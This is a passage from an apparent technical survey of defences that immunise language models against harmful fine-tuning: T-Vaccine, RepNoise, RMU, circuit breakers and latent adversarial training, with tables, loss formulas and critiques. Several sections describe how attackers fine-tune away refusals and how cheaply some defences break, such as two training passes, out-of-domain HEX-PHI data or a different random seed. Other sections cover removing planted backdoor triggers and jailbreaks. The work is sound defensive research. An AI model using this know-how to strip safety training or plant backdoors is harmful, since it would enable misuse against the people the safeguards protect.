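| Ordinary safety training | 1.00 | 14.37 | 30.94 | 71.89 | 79.24 | 95.00 | 33.76 |
| RepNoise | 1.80 | 12.97 | 26.55 | 50.90 | 63.27 | 93.00 | 45.28 |
| Vaccine | 1.20 | 9.18 | 23.75 | 45.71 | 59.88 | 92.00 | 34.25 |
| TAR | 0.40 | 11.38 | 19.16 | 35.73 | 53.69 | 94.20 | 45.50 |
| T-Vaccine | 0.80 | 4.39 | 14.97 | 30.34 | 48.30 | 92.40 | 23.45 |

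This is better evidence for Vaccine itself than the original experiment, where most of Vaccine's lead appeared even without harmful data. Here every model scored below 2 after training on film reviews alone, so the gaps in the other columns reflect resistance to harmful data.

T-Vaccine had the lowest harmful score at every share of harmful data above zero, but it offers only weak resistance, since nearly half of its answers were unsafe with 40% harmful data. At that share, a model with ordinary safety training did almost no better than one with none, which scored 81.04.

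The table reports single runs. If the test used about 500 prompts, as the scores suggest, a score near 15 has a standard error of about 1.6 points from sampling alone. T-Vaccine's 8.8-point lead over Vaccine at 10% is well beyond that sampling error. Its 4.2-point lead over TAR is less certain, though it also led TAR at the other three shares.

The gains over Vaccine were larger on two other customer tasks with 10% harmful data. The harmful score fell from 27.54 with Vaccine to 9.58 with T-Vaccine on news topics, and from 34.33 to 17.96 on school mathematics. Both methods reduced accuracy in mathematics to 14.0%, compared with 17.6% after ordinary safety training.

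Results on other models were mixed. On Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google, T-Vaccine scored 25.55, compared with 34.13 for Vaccine, but accuracy on film reviews was 90.2%, down from 94.4% with ordinary training. Vicuna-7B and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B left little room for improvement. Qwen2-7B scored only 2.59 with ordinary safety training and 2.40 with T-Vaccine.

The clearest result is that peak memory fell from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, because frozen layers don't need to store the intermediate values and gradients that a weight update requires. Training therefore fits on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card, such as an RTX 4090.

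### Whether targeting explains the gain

If perturbing the last layers weakens the defence, drawing more layers per step should eventually raise the harmful score, because the draw would include more of the last layers. The developers tried six values for the number of layers drawn per step.

| Layers drawn per step | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20.36 | 92.20 | 20.97 |
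| 8 | 14.97 | 92.40 | 23.45 |
| 10 | 14.17 | 92.40 | 25.19 |
| 12 | 15.77 | 92.80 | 26.99 |
| 15 | 14.37 | 91.60 | 29.80 |
| 17 | 14.17 | 91.20 | 29.97 |

The harmful score stayed flat as the number of perturbed layers rose from 8 to 17. So either perturbing too many layers starts to do damage somewhere between 17 and 32, or the gap between T-Vaccine and Vaccine has another cause. The main reason to sample eight layers is memory, since ten already need more than 24 gigabytes.

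The precision of the layer scores seems to matter little. Recomputing them at intervals from 100 to 600 steps gave harmful scores between 14.57 and 16.97, with no trend. Computing them from 100 harmful examples gave a harmful score of 13.97, while 300 gave 18.76 and 600 gave 16.37. The developers suggest that a larger set makes the layer scores less accurate, but more examples normally make an estimate more accurate, so random variation between training runs is a likelier cause. It would also explain why the harmful score fell from 19.76 at ρ = 4 to 10.56 at ρ = 5, then rose to 16.57 at ρ = 6.

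Even so, all 21 settings in these comparisons scored between 10.56 and 20.36, below Vaccine's 23.75, so T-Vaccine's advantage is unlikely to come from one lucky run. Its cause is harder to identify, because T-Vaccine also uses a larger bound, has harmful data that Vaccine lacks, and freezes most of the model at each step.

The larger bound probably doesn't explain T-Vaccine's advantage. T-Vaccine used ρ = 3 across eight layers, and Vaccine used ρ = 2 across 32. If all gradients were equal, the perturbation at each of these layers would have length 1.06 under T-Vaccine and 0.35 under Vaccine. But T-Vaccine's harmful score was still 14.77 with ρ = 1, which would also give 0.35 per layer. The comparison does favour T-Vaccine in another way, because its developers tried six bounds for it and ran Vaccine only at 2. They call 2 the best value in the original Vaccine paper, although bounds of 5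 and 10 gave lower harmful scores there, with some loss of accuracy. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that Vaccine's bound needs careful tuning.

The harmful examples don't seem to be responsible either. Always perturbing the first 20 layers, which requires no layer scores, did as well (14.60) as sampling layers by their scores (14.97). The comparison slightly favours the fixed choice, because the developers picked 20 after seeing which number of layers gave the lowest harmful score.

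Freezing is harder to rule out as an explanation. T-Vaccine draws eight of the 32 layers at each step, so it updates a layer about 1,000 times on average instead of 4,000. This could keep the model from memorising its 2,000 safety examples, even without perturbation. A run that drew and froze layers in the same way but left out the perturbation would measure this effect, but the paper reports no such run. The experiment with the first 20 layers is some evidence that freezing is not the whole explanation, because the paper describes changing only which layers are perturbed.

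The case for targeting therefore rests mostly on that experiment. The developers always started from the bottom layer, so they changed the number of perturbed layers and their position together. Perturbing the last 20 layers, or 20 chosen at random, would separate the two effects. The 2024 version of the paper has no such control in its main text or appendix.

The size of the effect is also hard to explain from Vaccine's formula. Vaccine already perturbs each layer in proportion to its gradient on the safe answers, although *Targeted Vaccine* describes the perturbation as uniform. Suppose the gradients in the last 12 layers are a third as long as those in the first 20. The last 12 then account for about 6% of ρ², and leaving them out lengthens the other perturbations by about 3%. It is unclear why such a small change would lower the harmful score by nine points. The last layers might have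 larger gradients on safe answers than on harmful ones, but the paper plots only the gradients on harmful ones.

A plot for harmless text would also be useful, because the gradient may reflect a layer's depth more than its role in safety. The norm of a transformer's residual stream usually grows with depth, and each layer normalises its input, so a change of a given size tends to matter less in later layers, whatever the text is about.

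### Which layers other researchers found important

Perturbing low layers has an advantage, because a vector added at layer 5, for example, also disturbs the hidden states of every later layer. Lu and colleagues' drift penalty, however, worked best at the final layer.

Most attempts to locate safety in a model point to its early and middle layers. *Surgery* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares seven methods, including T-Vaccine, which has the same first author. One group switched off neurons involved in safety and found that the first ten layers of Llama-2-7B-Chat were the most critical. Another compared hidden states on normal and malicious prompts and identified layers 6 to 14 of the same model. *Surgery* describes the results as largely consistent, but one of the seven methods, *Panacea* (2025), is a clear exception. This defence, applied by a provider during customer fine-tuning,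 gave more weight to early layers in Llama-2-7B, to middle and final layers in Gemma-2-9B, and to the final layer in Qwen2-7B. A rule of perturbing the first 20 layers may therefore suit Llama-2 better than other models.

The methods also measure different things. *SoK* (2025) reports an experiment that manipulated safety-related neurons in one group of layers at a time. Attacks succeeded 10.8% of the time with layers 2 to 8, 8.0% with layers 12 to 18, and 0.4% with layers 22 to 28. Manipulating all layers raised the success rate to 46.8%, so no single group accounts for most of the model's safety. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) rescales one layer at a time and counts how refusals change. It picked layer 13 in Llama-3 and layer 18 in Qwen2.5, but its search began at layer 11, so it could not have picked an early layer.

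Gradients may also be an unreliable way to find fragile layers. The justification for T-Vaccine's gradient score comes from research on sparse training, which uses gradients to decide which connections in a network to keep. *Aligned but Fragile* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured fragility directly by adding random noise to one layer's weights and recording how much the loss on safe answers rose. Two standard scores for deciding which weights to remove from a network gave a different pattern across layers. This doesn't refute T-Vaccine's choice, because those scores concern weights and T-Vaccine's concerns hidden states, but it is a reason to check T-Vaccine's score against a direct measurement.

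*SafeGene* (2026), a different kind of defence, does include a random-layer control. It transfers safety between models with small add-on modules. On Qwen2.5-7B, choosing layers based on data led to fewer successful attacks than choosing the same proportion at random, with similar accuracy.

*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (2025) provides the closest test of where to perturb during safety training. The researchers added random noise to the hidden states of ten chat models to imitate the errors introduced by more efficient ways of running a model. Noise in the first few layers damaged refusals most. In the three Llama models, only the first four layers were this sensitive. The researchers then compared safety training with noise in the sensitive layers, in the other layers, in all layers and in none. Noise in the sensitive layers alone worked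 best, which supports the idea that perturbing the right few layers can work better than perturbing all of them. But the noise was random, and the trained models were tested against approximation errors, which are much milder than an attack that keeps changing the weights.

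## RepNoise: turning the hidden states of harmful text into noise

Vaccine and T-Vaccine teach a model to keep refusing when its hidden states shift. They leave the knowledge needed for harmful answers in place, so an attacker who trains away the refusals can use it immediately. In *Representation Noising*, Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) tried to remove that knowledge. They suspected that harmful fine-tuning works quickly because safety training hides harmful abilities without removing them. Their method, RepNoise, trains the model until its hidden states on harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave an attacker little to recover.

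The group that had set out the four immunisation conditions designed RepNoise for the open-weight setting. RepNoise fits the perturb-then-train pattern only loosely, because it does not simulate an attack, search for a damaging change or bound the perturbation. Vaccine adds a vector to the hidden states and removes it after each step, whereas RepNoise permanently moves the hidden states towards noise.

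### The three-part loss

RepNoise needs each harmful question twice, once with a harmful answer and once with a refusal. For the main experiment, Rosati and colleagues used 10,000 such pairs from BeaverTails. Training lowers a loss with three parts:

$$L=L_{\text{safe}}+\lambda_n D_{\text{noise}}-\lambda_a\log L_{\text{harm}}$$

L_safe is the ordinary loss on the refusals, and lowering it keeps the model fluent and safe. D_noise is the distance between the hidden states on harmful answers and Gaussian noise. L_harm is the loss on the harmful answers. Because of its minus sign, lowering the total raises L_harm, which makes the harmful answers less probable. This technique is called gradient ascent. L_harm can grow without limit and could swamp the other two terms, so the formula uses its logarithm, which grows more slowly. A rise in L_harm from 10 to 100 increases the logarithm by 2.3, the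 same as a rise from 1 to 10.

The program computes D_noise and L_harm at every layer and averages each across the layers. To get L_harm at a middle layer, it takes that layer's hidden states and applies the model's final output matrix, which normally turns the last hidden state into next-token probabilities. It skips the question's tokens because the model still has to understand a harmful question to refuse it.

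The hidden states here are the vectors that each layer's feed-forward part produces, before they are added to the residual stream. Rosati and colleagues chose this point because the states after the addition are much like those of the layer below. The drawback is that the noise term does not act directly on the token's original embedding or the output of the attention modules, which the residual stream also carries.

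In the main experiment, λ_a was 1 and λ_n was 0.001. These symbols follow the paper's algorithm, and its main equation swaps them. One pass through the 10,000 pairs took just under two hours on four A40 GPUs.

### The argument from information theory

The argument for noise uses *mutual information*, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. Suppose a model receives one of four equally likely texts. The mutual information between the text and the hidden states is two bits if you can always identify the text from the hidden states, and zero if the hidden states follow the same distribution whichever text the model receives.

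Rosati and colleagues begin with a model of how likely training is to move a network from one set of weights to another. In this model, an attack is less likely to succeed if the loss on harmful text starts high and if the gradients during training are large. (The second condition is debatable, because large gradients also let training move faster.) Gradient ascent raises the starting loss and lowers the mutual information between the hidden states and the harmful answer. But it can do both by changing only the last few layers. The earlier hidden states then still contain what the network needs to produce the answer, so an attacker only has to repair the last layers.

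The noise term is there to close this gap. A text X determines the hidden states Z, and these determine the output Y. Each stage can lose information about the text but cannot create any, which gives the *data processing inequality*:

$$I(X;Y)\le I(X;Z)$$

If the hidden states follow the same Gaussian distribution for every harmful text, they carry no information about the text, so the output cannot carry any either.

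This holds for a model with fixed weights, but the attacker changes the weights. The model still receives the text as input, so further training can make the hidden states informative again. Any estimate of how long that takes depends on the model of training, which Rosati and colleagues simplified heavily. They set one of its terms to zero, though they acknowledged that it might play a major role.

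### Measuring the distance to noise

The natural measure of distance here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. Computing it requires the probability density of the hidden states, and the developer has only samples. Rosati and colleagues therefore used *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), which needs nothing but samples and lets the program compute gradients. It rests on a similarity score k between two vectors, which is 1 if they coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

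$$k(a,b)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

For hidden states z and noise samples n, the squared MMD is the average similarity among the hidden states, plus the average similarity among the noise samples, minus twice the average similarity between the two groups:

$$\text{MMD}^2=\overline{k(z,z')}+\overline{k(n,n')}-2\,\overline{k(z,n)}$$

Suppose each hidden state is a single number, σ = 1, and the two noise samples are −1 and 1. If the hidden states of two harmful texts are both 4, the three averages are 1, 0.57 and 0.006, and the squared MMD is about 1.56. If the hidden states are instead −1 and 1, all three averages are 0.57 and the squared MMD is zero.

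In the second case, however, the hidden state still identifies the input text. The theory requires the hidden states for *each* text to be distributed like noise, but MMD compares a batch of hidden states from different texts with a batch of noise. A model can match the noise by giving each text its own random-looking hidden state, which preserves the information much as an encrypted message preserves the original. Even a perfect score on the noise term would therefore not show that the information had been removed.

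### Resistance on Llama-2-7B-chat

Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, the version with Meta's safety training, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples from BeaverTails at three learning rates. A classifier rated the model's answers to 300 unseen harmful questions from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The table shows average ratings, so they are not directly comparable with the harmful scores in the Vaccine papers. Each row gives the attacker's learning rate and number of examples.

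| Attack | No defence | More safety training | Vaccine, ρ = 1 | Vaccine, ρ = 10 | Gradient ascent alone | Ascent plus safe data | Security Vectors | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before attack | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.00003, 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003, 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
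| 0.00006, 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.00006, 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.00008, 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 0.00008, 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

Vaccine lowered the rating from 0.47 to 0.28 against the weakest attack. With 10,000 examples at the same learning rate, it made almost no difference. The undefended model reached 0.74, the model with Vaccine 0.72 to 0.73, and the model with RepNoise 0.12. Raising Vaccine's bound from 1 to 10 also had little effect, although the same change had lowered the harmful score by about ten points in Vaccine's original tests. Security Vectors, the only other method with much effect, requires the provider to control the fine-tuning. The provider attaches an adapter that has already learned the harmful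 data, so the model has little left to learn during the customer's training.

RepNoise's lead is too large for noise in the ratings to explain. A second judge, an OpenAI model with a five-point scale, gave similar results. It scored the attacked model 4.27 without a defence and 1.81 with RepNoise, compared with 1.23 for the original model. At the highest learning rate, 1,000 examples were enough to break the undefended model, but 10,000 did not break the model defended with RepNoise, so the attacker needs at least ten times as many steps.

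The table does show the best case for the defender, because RepNoise was trained on the same examples that the attacker used. Huang and colleagues rule out any overlap between the immunisation and attack datasets, so this would not be a valid test by their standard. But Rosati and colleagues also split the data, immunising with 5,000 examples and attacking with 5,000 others. RepNoise then scored between 0.08 and 0.12 at the three learning rates, so its success does not depend on training with the attacker's exact examples.

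RepNoise also worked on a different task, in which the attacker trained the model to continue toxic text. The undefended model's toxicity reached 0.74, while the defended model's never exceeded 0.07. With settings found by a separate search for each model, RepNoise also kept every post-attack rating at 0.12 or lower on Llama-2-13B-chat and four Qwen models of up to seven billion weights.

Some of these low ratings come from models that can no longer write coherently. A Qwen model under attack answered a question about taking corn from the roadside with "corn corn is considered stolen by people who are eating corn", and the classifier counts such text as harmless. In the open-weight setting, a model that breaks down under harmful training is still no use to the attacker, so the breakdown offers some protection, but it doesn't show that the model still refuses harmful requests. CTRAP, a later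 defence, aims for this breakdown deliberately. *Token Buncher* (2025) describes it as setting up the model so that harmful fine-tuning destroys its general command of language but harmless fine-tuning does not.

### Harmless tasks and harmless training

RepNoise changed Llama-2-7B-chat's scores by at most 0.02 on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and bias. It had a larger effect on harmless questions that sound dangerous. The share the model answered fully fell from 88% to 71%, mostly because it gave more partial refusals. Rosati and colleagues call the increase in refusals small, but a 17-point drop in full answers seems too large for that description.

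To test trainability, they fine-tuned both models on five tasks that turn ordinary sentences into structured data, such as a restaurant description into a list of its name, price range and rating. The two models learned equally well. On the restaurant task, for instance, both scored 0.74 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer.

They then attacked the fine-tuned models with 1,000 harmful examples at the lowest learning rate. RepNoise's protection mostly survived. The defended models scored at or below 0.08 after fine-tuning on four of the tasks and 0.27 after the fifth, which used news text, while the undefended models scored between 0.55 and 0.75.

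Rosati and colleagues also repeated two fine-tuning tests by Qi and colleagues, with less favourable results. Training on Alpaca, the harmless instruction dataset, raised the undefended model's harmfulness rating from 1.02 to 1.68 on a five-point scale, and the RepNoise model's from 1.16 to 2.13. Rosati and colleagues count this as a successful defence because both ratings stayed low, but RepNoise did slightly worse than no defence. Training on ten examples of absolute obedience raised the undefended model's rating to 4.2 and the RepNoise model's to 3.4, which is still a large loss of safety.

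### Unseen kinds of harm

RepNoise generalised well to unseen categories of harm within BeaverTails. Rosati and colleagues left out five categories during immunisation, including violence and privacy violations, and then attacked the model with 1,000 examples from them. The immunised model's ratings stayed between 0.00 and 0.14, while the undefended model's ranged from 0.40 to 0.81.

RepNoise failed against an attack using data from outside BeaverTails. HEX-PHI is a similar collection of harmful questions, but with different sources, formatting and some new categories, such as malware. When Rosati and colleagues trained a RepNoise model on 100 of its questions, going through them 25 times, the rating rose to 0.74, compared with 0.06 after the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples.

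The attack took only about 50 training steps at the batch size used, whereas the model had withstood more than a thousand steps on BeaverTails. The harmful answers in the attack came from a Llama-2 model fine-tuned on BeaverTails to be harmful, so the main difference was probably the questions. Adding 230 other HEX-PHI questions to the immunisation data lowered the rating to 0.01. A defender can therefore extend the protection, but only to data they have thought of.

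Protection did not reliably carry over between tasks. A model immunised with BeaverTails scored 0.63 after the weakest toxic-text attack, worse than the undefended model's 0.40. A model immunised with toxic text resisted the weakest BeaverTails attack but scored 0.64 after the strongest. Under the immunisation conditions, RepNoise therefore has in-domain generalisation but little cross-domain generalisation.

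### Small changes that break the defence

A stronger attack succeeds even on BeaverTails. Two passes through the 10,000 examples at the highest learning rate in the table were enough, as was a single pass at a learning rate of 0.0003, which gave a rating of 0.74. The group estimates that one pass takes 26 minutes on rented processors that cost 1.40 Canadian dollars an hour. RepNoise multiplies the attacker's work by at least ten, but the attack is still very cheap because two passes would take less than an hour.

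The defence is also sensitive to the settings the developer chooses. Rosati and colleagues changed one setting at a time and repeated the strongest attack from the main table, after which the undefended model had a rating of 0.73.

| RepNoise setting | Rating after the attack |
|---|---|
| Main settings | 0.12 |
| Noise weight 0.01 instead of 0.001 | 0.38 |
| Noise weight 0.0001 | 0.75 |
| Noise weight 4 | 0.65 |
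| Immunisation learning rate doubled | 0.74 |
| Two passes through the immunisation data instead of one | 0.78 |
| 2,500 immunisation examples instead of 10,000 | 0.68 |
| Random seed 7 instead of 42 | 0.75 |
| Random seed 17 | 0.77 |

The random seed fixes only chance details of a run, such as the order of the examples and the noise samples. Two of the three seeds in the table produced a model with no protection against this attack, although elsewhere the paper contradicts the result for seed 17 and reports that the defence held. The group searched for the other settings with seed 42 and apparently judged them by this same attack, though it did not choose that seed because of its results. The 0.12 in the main table is therefore close to the best RepNoise can do, and a developer who ran it once with a new seed could easily get no protection. The developer could test several runs and release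 the best model, but could test only against attacks they can anticipate.

This variation also makes it hard to tell which part of the loss protects the model. Without the noise term, the rating under the strongest attack was 0.71, but the complete method scored 0.75 and 0.77 under other seeds, so this result doesn't show that the noise term matters. Without gradient ascent, the model scored 0.77 after even the weakest attack, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model, so the noise term alone seems to have made the model easier to corrupt.

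### Whether the information is gone

Rosati and colleagues attribute RepNoise's success to depth, meaning that it removes harmful information at every layer and not just near the output. In one test, they read next-token predictions off each layer, as RepNoise's loss also does. Ordinary gradient ascent with safe data made harmful text improbable mainly in the last layers, while RepNoise did so at every layer. This confirms that the training worked as designed, but it is weak evidence for the explanation because RepNoise is trained to lower almost exactly these probabilities.

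The layer-freezing test is more informative. The group ran RepNoise again while holding some layers fixed, then attacked the resulting models.

| Layers held fixed during RepNoise | 0.00003, 1,000 | 0.00003, 10,000 | 0.00006, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Last layer | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Layers 20–31 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Layers 10–20 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Layers 0–10 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
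| No defence | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

RepNoise did not work at all without changes to the early layers, which fits the other evidence that early and middle layers matter most for safety in Llama-2. This suggests that RepNoise has to change the early layers, but it doesn't show whether those changes remove information or do something else. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* goes further than the test supports when it concludes that the removal of harmful information has to begin in the early layers.

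Some of the figures are also suspect. Fixing the last layer alone gave 0.67 in the middle column, but fixing layers 20 to 31, which include the last one, gave 0.13. Chance variation between runs probably explains the discrepancy. The contrast between early and late layers is too large and consistent to be explained this way, but the smaller differences may be due to chance.

Probes come closer to measuring information directly. Rosati and colleagues used 15,000 examples to train a linear classifier on each layer's hidden states to tell harmful question-and-answer pairs from harmless ones. On an earlier version of the RepNoise model, with the disputed weight set to 4, the probes were significantly less accurate than on the original model. On a RepNoise model with the main settings, average accuracy was only 0.003 lower than on the original, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.065).

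This is a problem for the theory because, in the table of settings, the version that lost more information was the one that failed to resist the strongest attack. The weight of 4 reduced what the probes could detect and gave a rating of 0.65 under that attack, while the weight of 0.001 barely affected the probes and gave 0.12.

The probes test whether hidden states reveal that a text is harmful, but an attacker needs the model to have the knowledge to write such a text. A model could lose one ability without losing the other, so the probes can't prove that harmful knowledge survived. But they also don't support the claim that the version of RepNoise that worked removed this knowledge.

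Three of the failures suggest that RepNoise does not remove harmful knowledge. If it did, a second pass through the immunisation data should have removed more of that knowledge, but instead the defence collapsed. Fifty steps on HEX-PHI should not have been enough to bring the knowledge back. The method should also have worked on a model without safety training. On the plain Llama-2-7B, it made harmful answers improbable, lowering the rating before any attack from 0.58 to 0.08, but it did not make them hard to relearn. Even at the lowest learning rate, 10,000 harmful examples raised the rating to 0.63.

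RepNoise may be better described as moving the weights to a point from which the attack makes slow progress, a description Rosati and colleagues suggest when discussing the probes. That would explain why the protection depends so much on the settings, the seed and the attacker's data.

### Two related targets: a fixed random vector and the opposite of the original

RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, also disrupts hidden states, but it sends them all to one place. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduces it as a way to remove dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security. The developer draws a random vector u of length 1 once and keeps it for the whole of training. With h for the current hidden state and h₀ for the original model's, the loss is

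$$L=\|h_{\text{forget}}-c\,u\|^2+\alpha\,\|h_{\text{retain}}-h_{0,\text{retain}}\|^2$$

The first part pulls the hidden states on dangerous text towards c·u, where c sets the length of the target. The second keeps the hidden states on ordinary Wikipedia text where they were. RMU computes both parts at one layer, the seventh in a seven-billion-weight model, and updates only that layer and the two below it. An earlier version steered the hidden states towards a direction that represented being a novice in the subject. The developers dropped this after finding that the effect came from making the hidden states much longer, and that a random direction worked just as well.

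The right length varies between models. The developers set c to 6.5 for one model and 300 for two others. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes a variant, Adaptive RMU, that scales the target to the length of the original hidden state instead of using a fixed value.

RepNoise draws new noise at every step, which would be a mistake in a method that pulls hidden states towards a single vector. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) tested a method of that kind, related to RMU. With a fixed random vector, accuracy on questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 54.4% to 26.5%, close to guessing among four options. The method failed when it drew a new vector at each step, because the updates conflicted and cancelled out. RepNoise avoids this problem because it uses MMD to match the hidden states to a distribution, which stays the same even though the samples change.

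After RMU, linear probes could barely do better than chance at picking the right answers from the hidden states. But RMU's developers caution that it "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes only three layers. When they took a model treated with the first version of RMU and fine-tuned it on the computer-security texts, its performance came back. So knowledge that a probe fails to detect can still be easy to recover, whereas the RepNoise model that resisted best had almost normal probe results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes RMU's weakness to its changing hidden states mostly along the few directions in which they vary most, where training can easily reverse the change. The paper proposes a variant that changes them only in the remaining directions.

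*Circuit breakers* do without a random target. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, require only that hidden states on harmful text stop resembling the original ones, a technique they call representation rerouting. The loss is the cosine similarity between the new hidden state h and the original h₀, cut off at zero:

$$L_{\text{reroute}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{h\cdot h_0}{\|h\|\,\|h_0\|}\right)$$

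If the original state was (3, 4), a new state of (4, 3) has a loss of 0.96. A new state of (4, −3), at right angles to the original, has a loss of zero, so training stops pushing the state further away. As in RMU, a second term keeps the hidden states on harmless text near their original values. Its weight starts at zero and grows during training, while the weight of the rerouting term falls by half.

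Zou and colleagues applied the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained low-rank adapters for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. RMU's loss failed to converge when they tried it in this setup. Drawing new random vectors at each step worked if all their entries were positive but failed if the entries were centred on zero. The likely reason, as in *Beyond Forgetting*, is that positive vectors all point in roughly the same direction, so their effects add up, while the effects of zero-centred vectors cancel.

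Circuit breakers target attacks through the prompt, where the weights stay fixed. When an attacker gets a safety-trained model past its refusal, the model normally continues with the harmful answer. With circuit breakers, starting that answer disrupts the hidden states and the text becomes incoherent. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average success rate over ten conditions, nine of them attacks, fell from 38.1% to 3.8%, with almost no loss on general tests. RepNoise gave little protection against prompt attacks. It lowered the success rate of one optimised prompt attack from 11% to 5%, a difference that could be due to chance.

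None of those conditions involved fine-tuning, and the rerouting loss gives no reason to expect much protection against it. Rotating every harmful hidden state by 90 degrees, as when (3, 4) becomes (4, −3), reduces the loss to zero without destroying any information. The later layers can no longer use the rotated states, but an attacker who has the weights can train them to.

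## Latent adversarial training: searching for the hidden state that elicits harm

RepNoise, RMU and circuit breakers all push the hidden states of harmful text away from their original values. *Latent adversarial training* (LAT) instead perturbs the hidden states and trains the model to withstand the change, as Vaccine does. LAT usually takes several gradient steps to find a damaging perturbation, where Vaccine takes one, and a later version searches for a perturbation that elicits a particular harmful answer. Its developers built it mainly to stop jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's refusals) and remove backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training). As a side effect, LAT has so far made models modestly more resistant to harmful fine-tuning.

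### The untargeted form

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried to fix failures that a developer has not yet found. Ordinary adversarial training needs an input that causes the failure, and nobody can search every possible input. Latent adversarial training instead searches for a change to the hidden states that causes it. For example, a backdoor may respond to a single odd keyword, but a change to the hidden states might trigger the same behaviour without it. The search can also reach hidden states that no real input would produce, which Casper and colleagues hope will cover attacks nobody has thought of. They were not trying to stop an attacker who can alter the hidden states directly.

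In this form the search is *untargeted*, meaning it looks for whatever change most raises the loss on the good answer. Casper and colleagues planted backdoors in an image classifier, a text classifier and a chat model, then fine-tuned each on clean data while perturbing either the input (for text, the vectors representing the input tokens) or the hidden states at one layer. As a control, they added random vectors to the same hidden states.

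LAT did best on images. Models were tested on both normal accuracy and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack absent from training, and LAT improved the trade-off between the two 68% more than perturbing the input did. Its advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch on the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by a natural feature of the scene. On the text classifier, LAT's advantage was about 1%.

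The results for Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. Casper and colleagues first trained it on equal numbers of desirable and undesirable examples and eight backdoors, each linking a keyword to a string of nonsense. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing layer 4 of 32. With data from BeaverTails, LAT was better than input perturbation at making the model forget undesirable text but worse at removing the backdoors. With a dataset of chatbot answers from Anthropic, LAT was better than input perturbation at removing the same backdoors. In some configurations, all three kinds of perturbation entrenched a backdoor. Casper and colleagues warn that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer and that they know of no principled way to set the perturbation bound.

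### Aiming at a harmful answer

An untargeted search can succeed in raising the loss on a refusal without making the model harmful. Suppose a model asked how to rob a bank refuses with probability 0.90, gives a plan with probability 0.02 and produces nonsense with probability 0.08. A perturbation that changes these probabilities to 0.10, 0.02 and 0.88 raises the loss on the refusal from 0.11 to 2.30, but training against this perturbation teaches the model only to avoid nonsense.

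Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, therefore used a *targeted* search, which looks for the change that makes a chosen harmful answer most probable. Write f for the layers below the point where the perturbation enters and g for the layers above it. For a prompt x with a safe answer y and a harmful answer ỹ, the two searches are

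$$\begin{aligned}\text{untargeted:}\quad&\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,y\big)\\ \text{targeted:}\quad&\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L\big(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)\end{aligned}$$

Here ε is the perturbation bound. In both forms, the developer then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the safe answer, L(g(f(x) + δ*), y), with the perturbation in place. In the bank example, the perturbation that produces nonsense does not help the targeted search, because it leaves the loss on the plan at 3.9. A perturbation that raises the plan's probability to 0.85 lowers this loss to 0.16.

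For jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues gave both the search and the training a second term. With P for the probability of an answer under the perturbation, the losses are

$$\begin{aligned}L_{\text{attack}}&=-\log P(\tilde y)-\log\big(1-P(y)\big)\\ L_{\text{defence}}&=-\log P(y)-\log\big(1-P(\tilde y)\big)\end{aligned}$$

The search lowers the first loss by making the harmful answer more likely and the refusal less likely, and training lowers the second by doing the reverse. The last term of the defence loss is 2.3 when the harmful answer has a probability of 0.9, and 0.01 when the probability is 0.01. The term therefore has little effect once the harmful answer is improbable, whereas the gradient ascent in RepNoise keeps pushing that probability down.

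### One training step

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026), a paper on another defence, gives exact settings for its own version of LAT. One round of training with those settings runs as follows.

1. The program takes a batch of harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal.
2. It splits the model at the chosen layers and adds a vector δ to the hidden states there, but only at the tokens of the prompt.
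3. It improves δ with 16 steps of projected gradient descent, under a bound of 6.
4. It holds δ fixed and updates the weights four times, so that the refusal becomes more probable and the harmful answer less probable.

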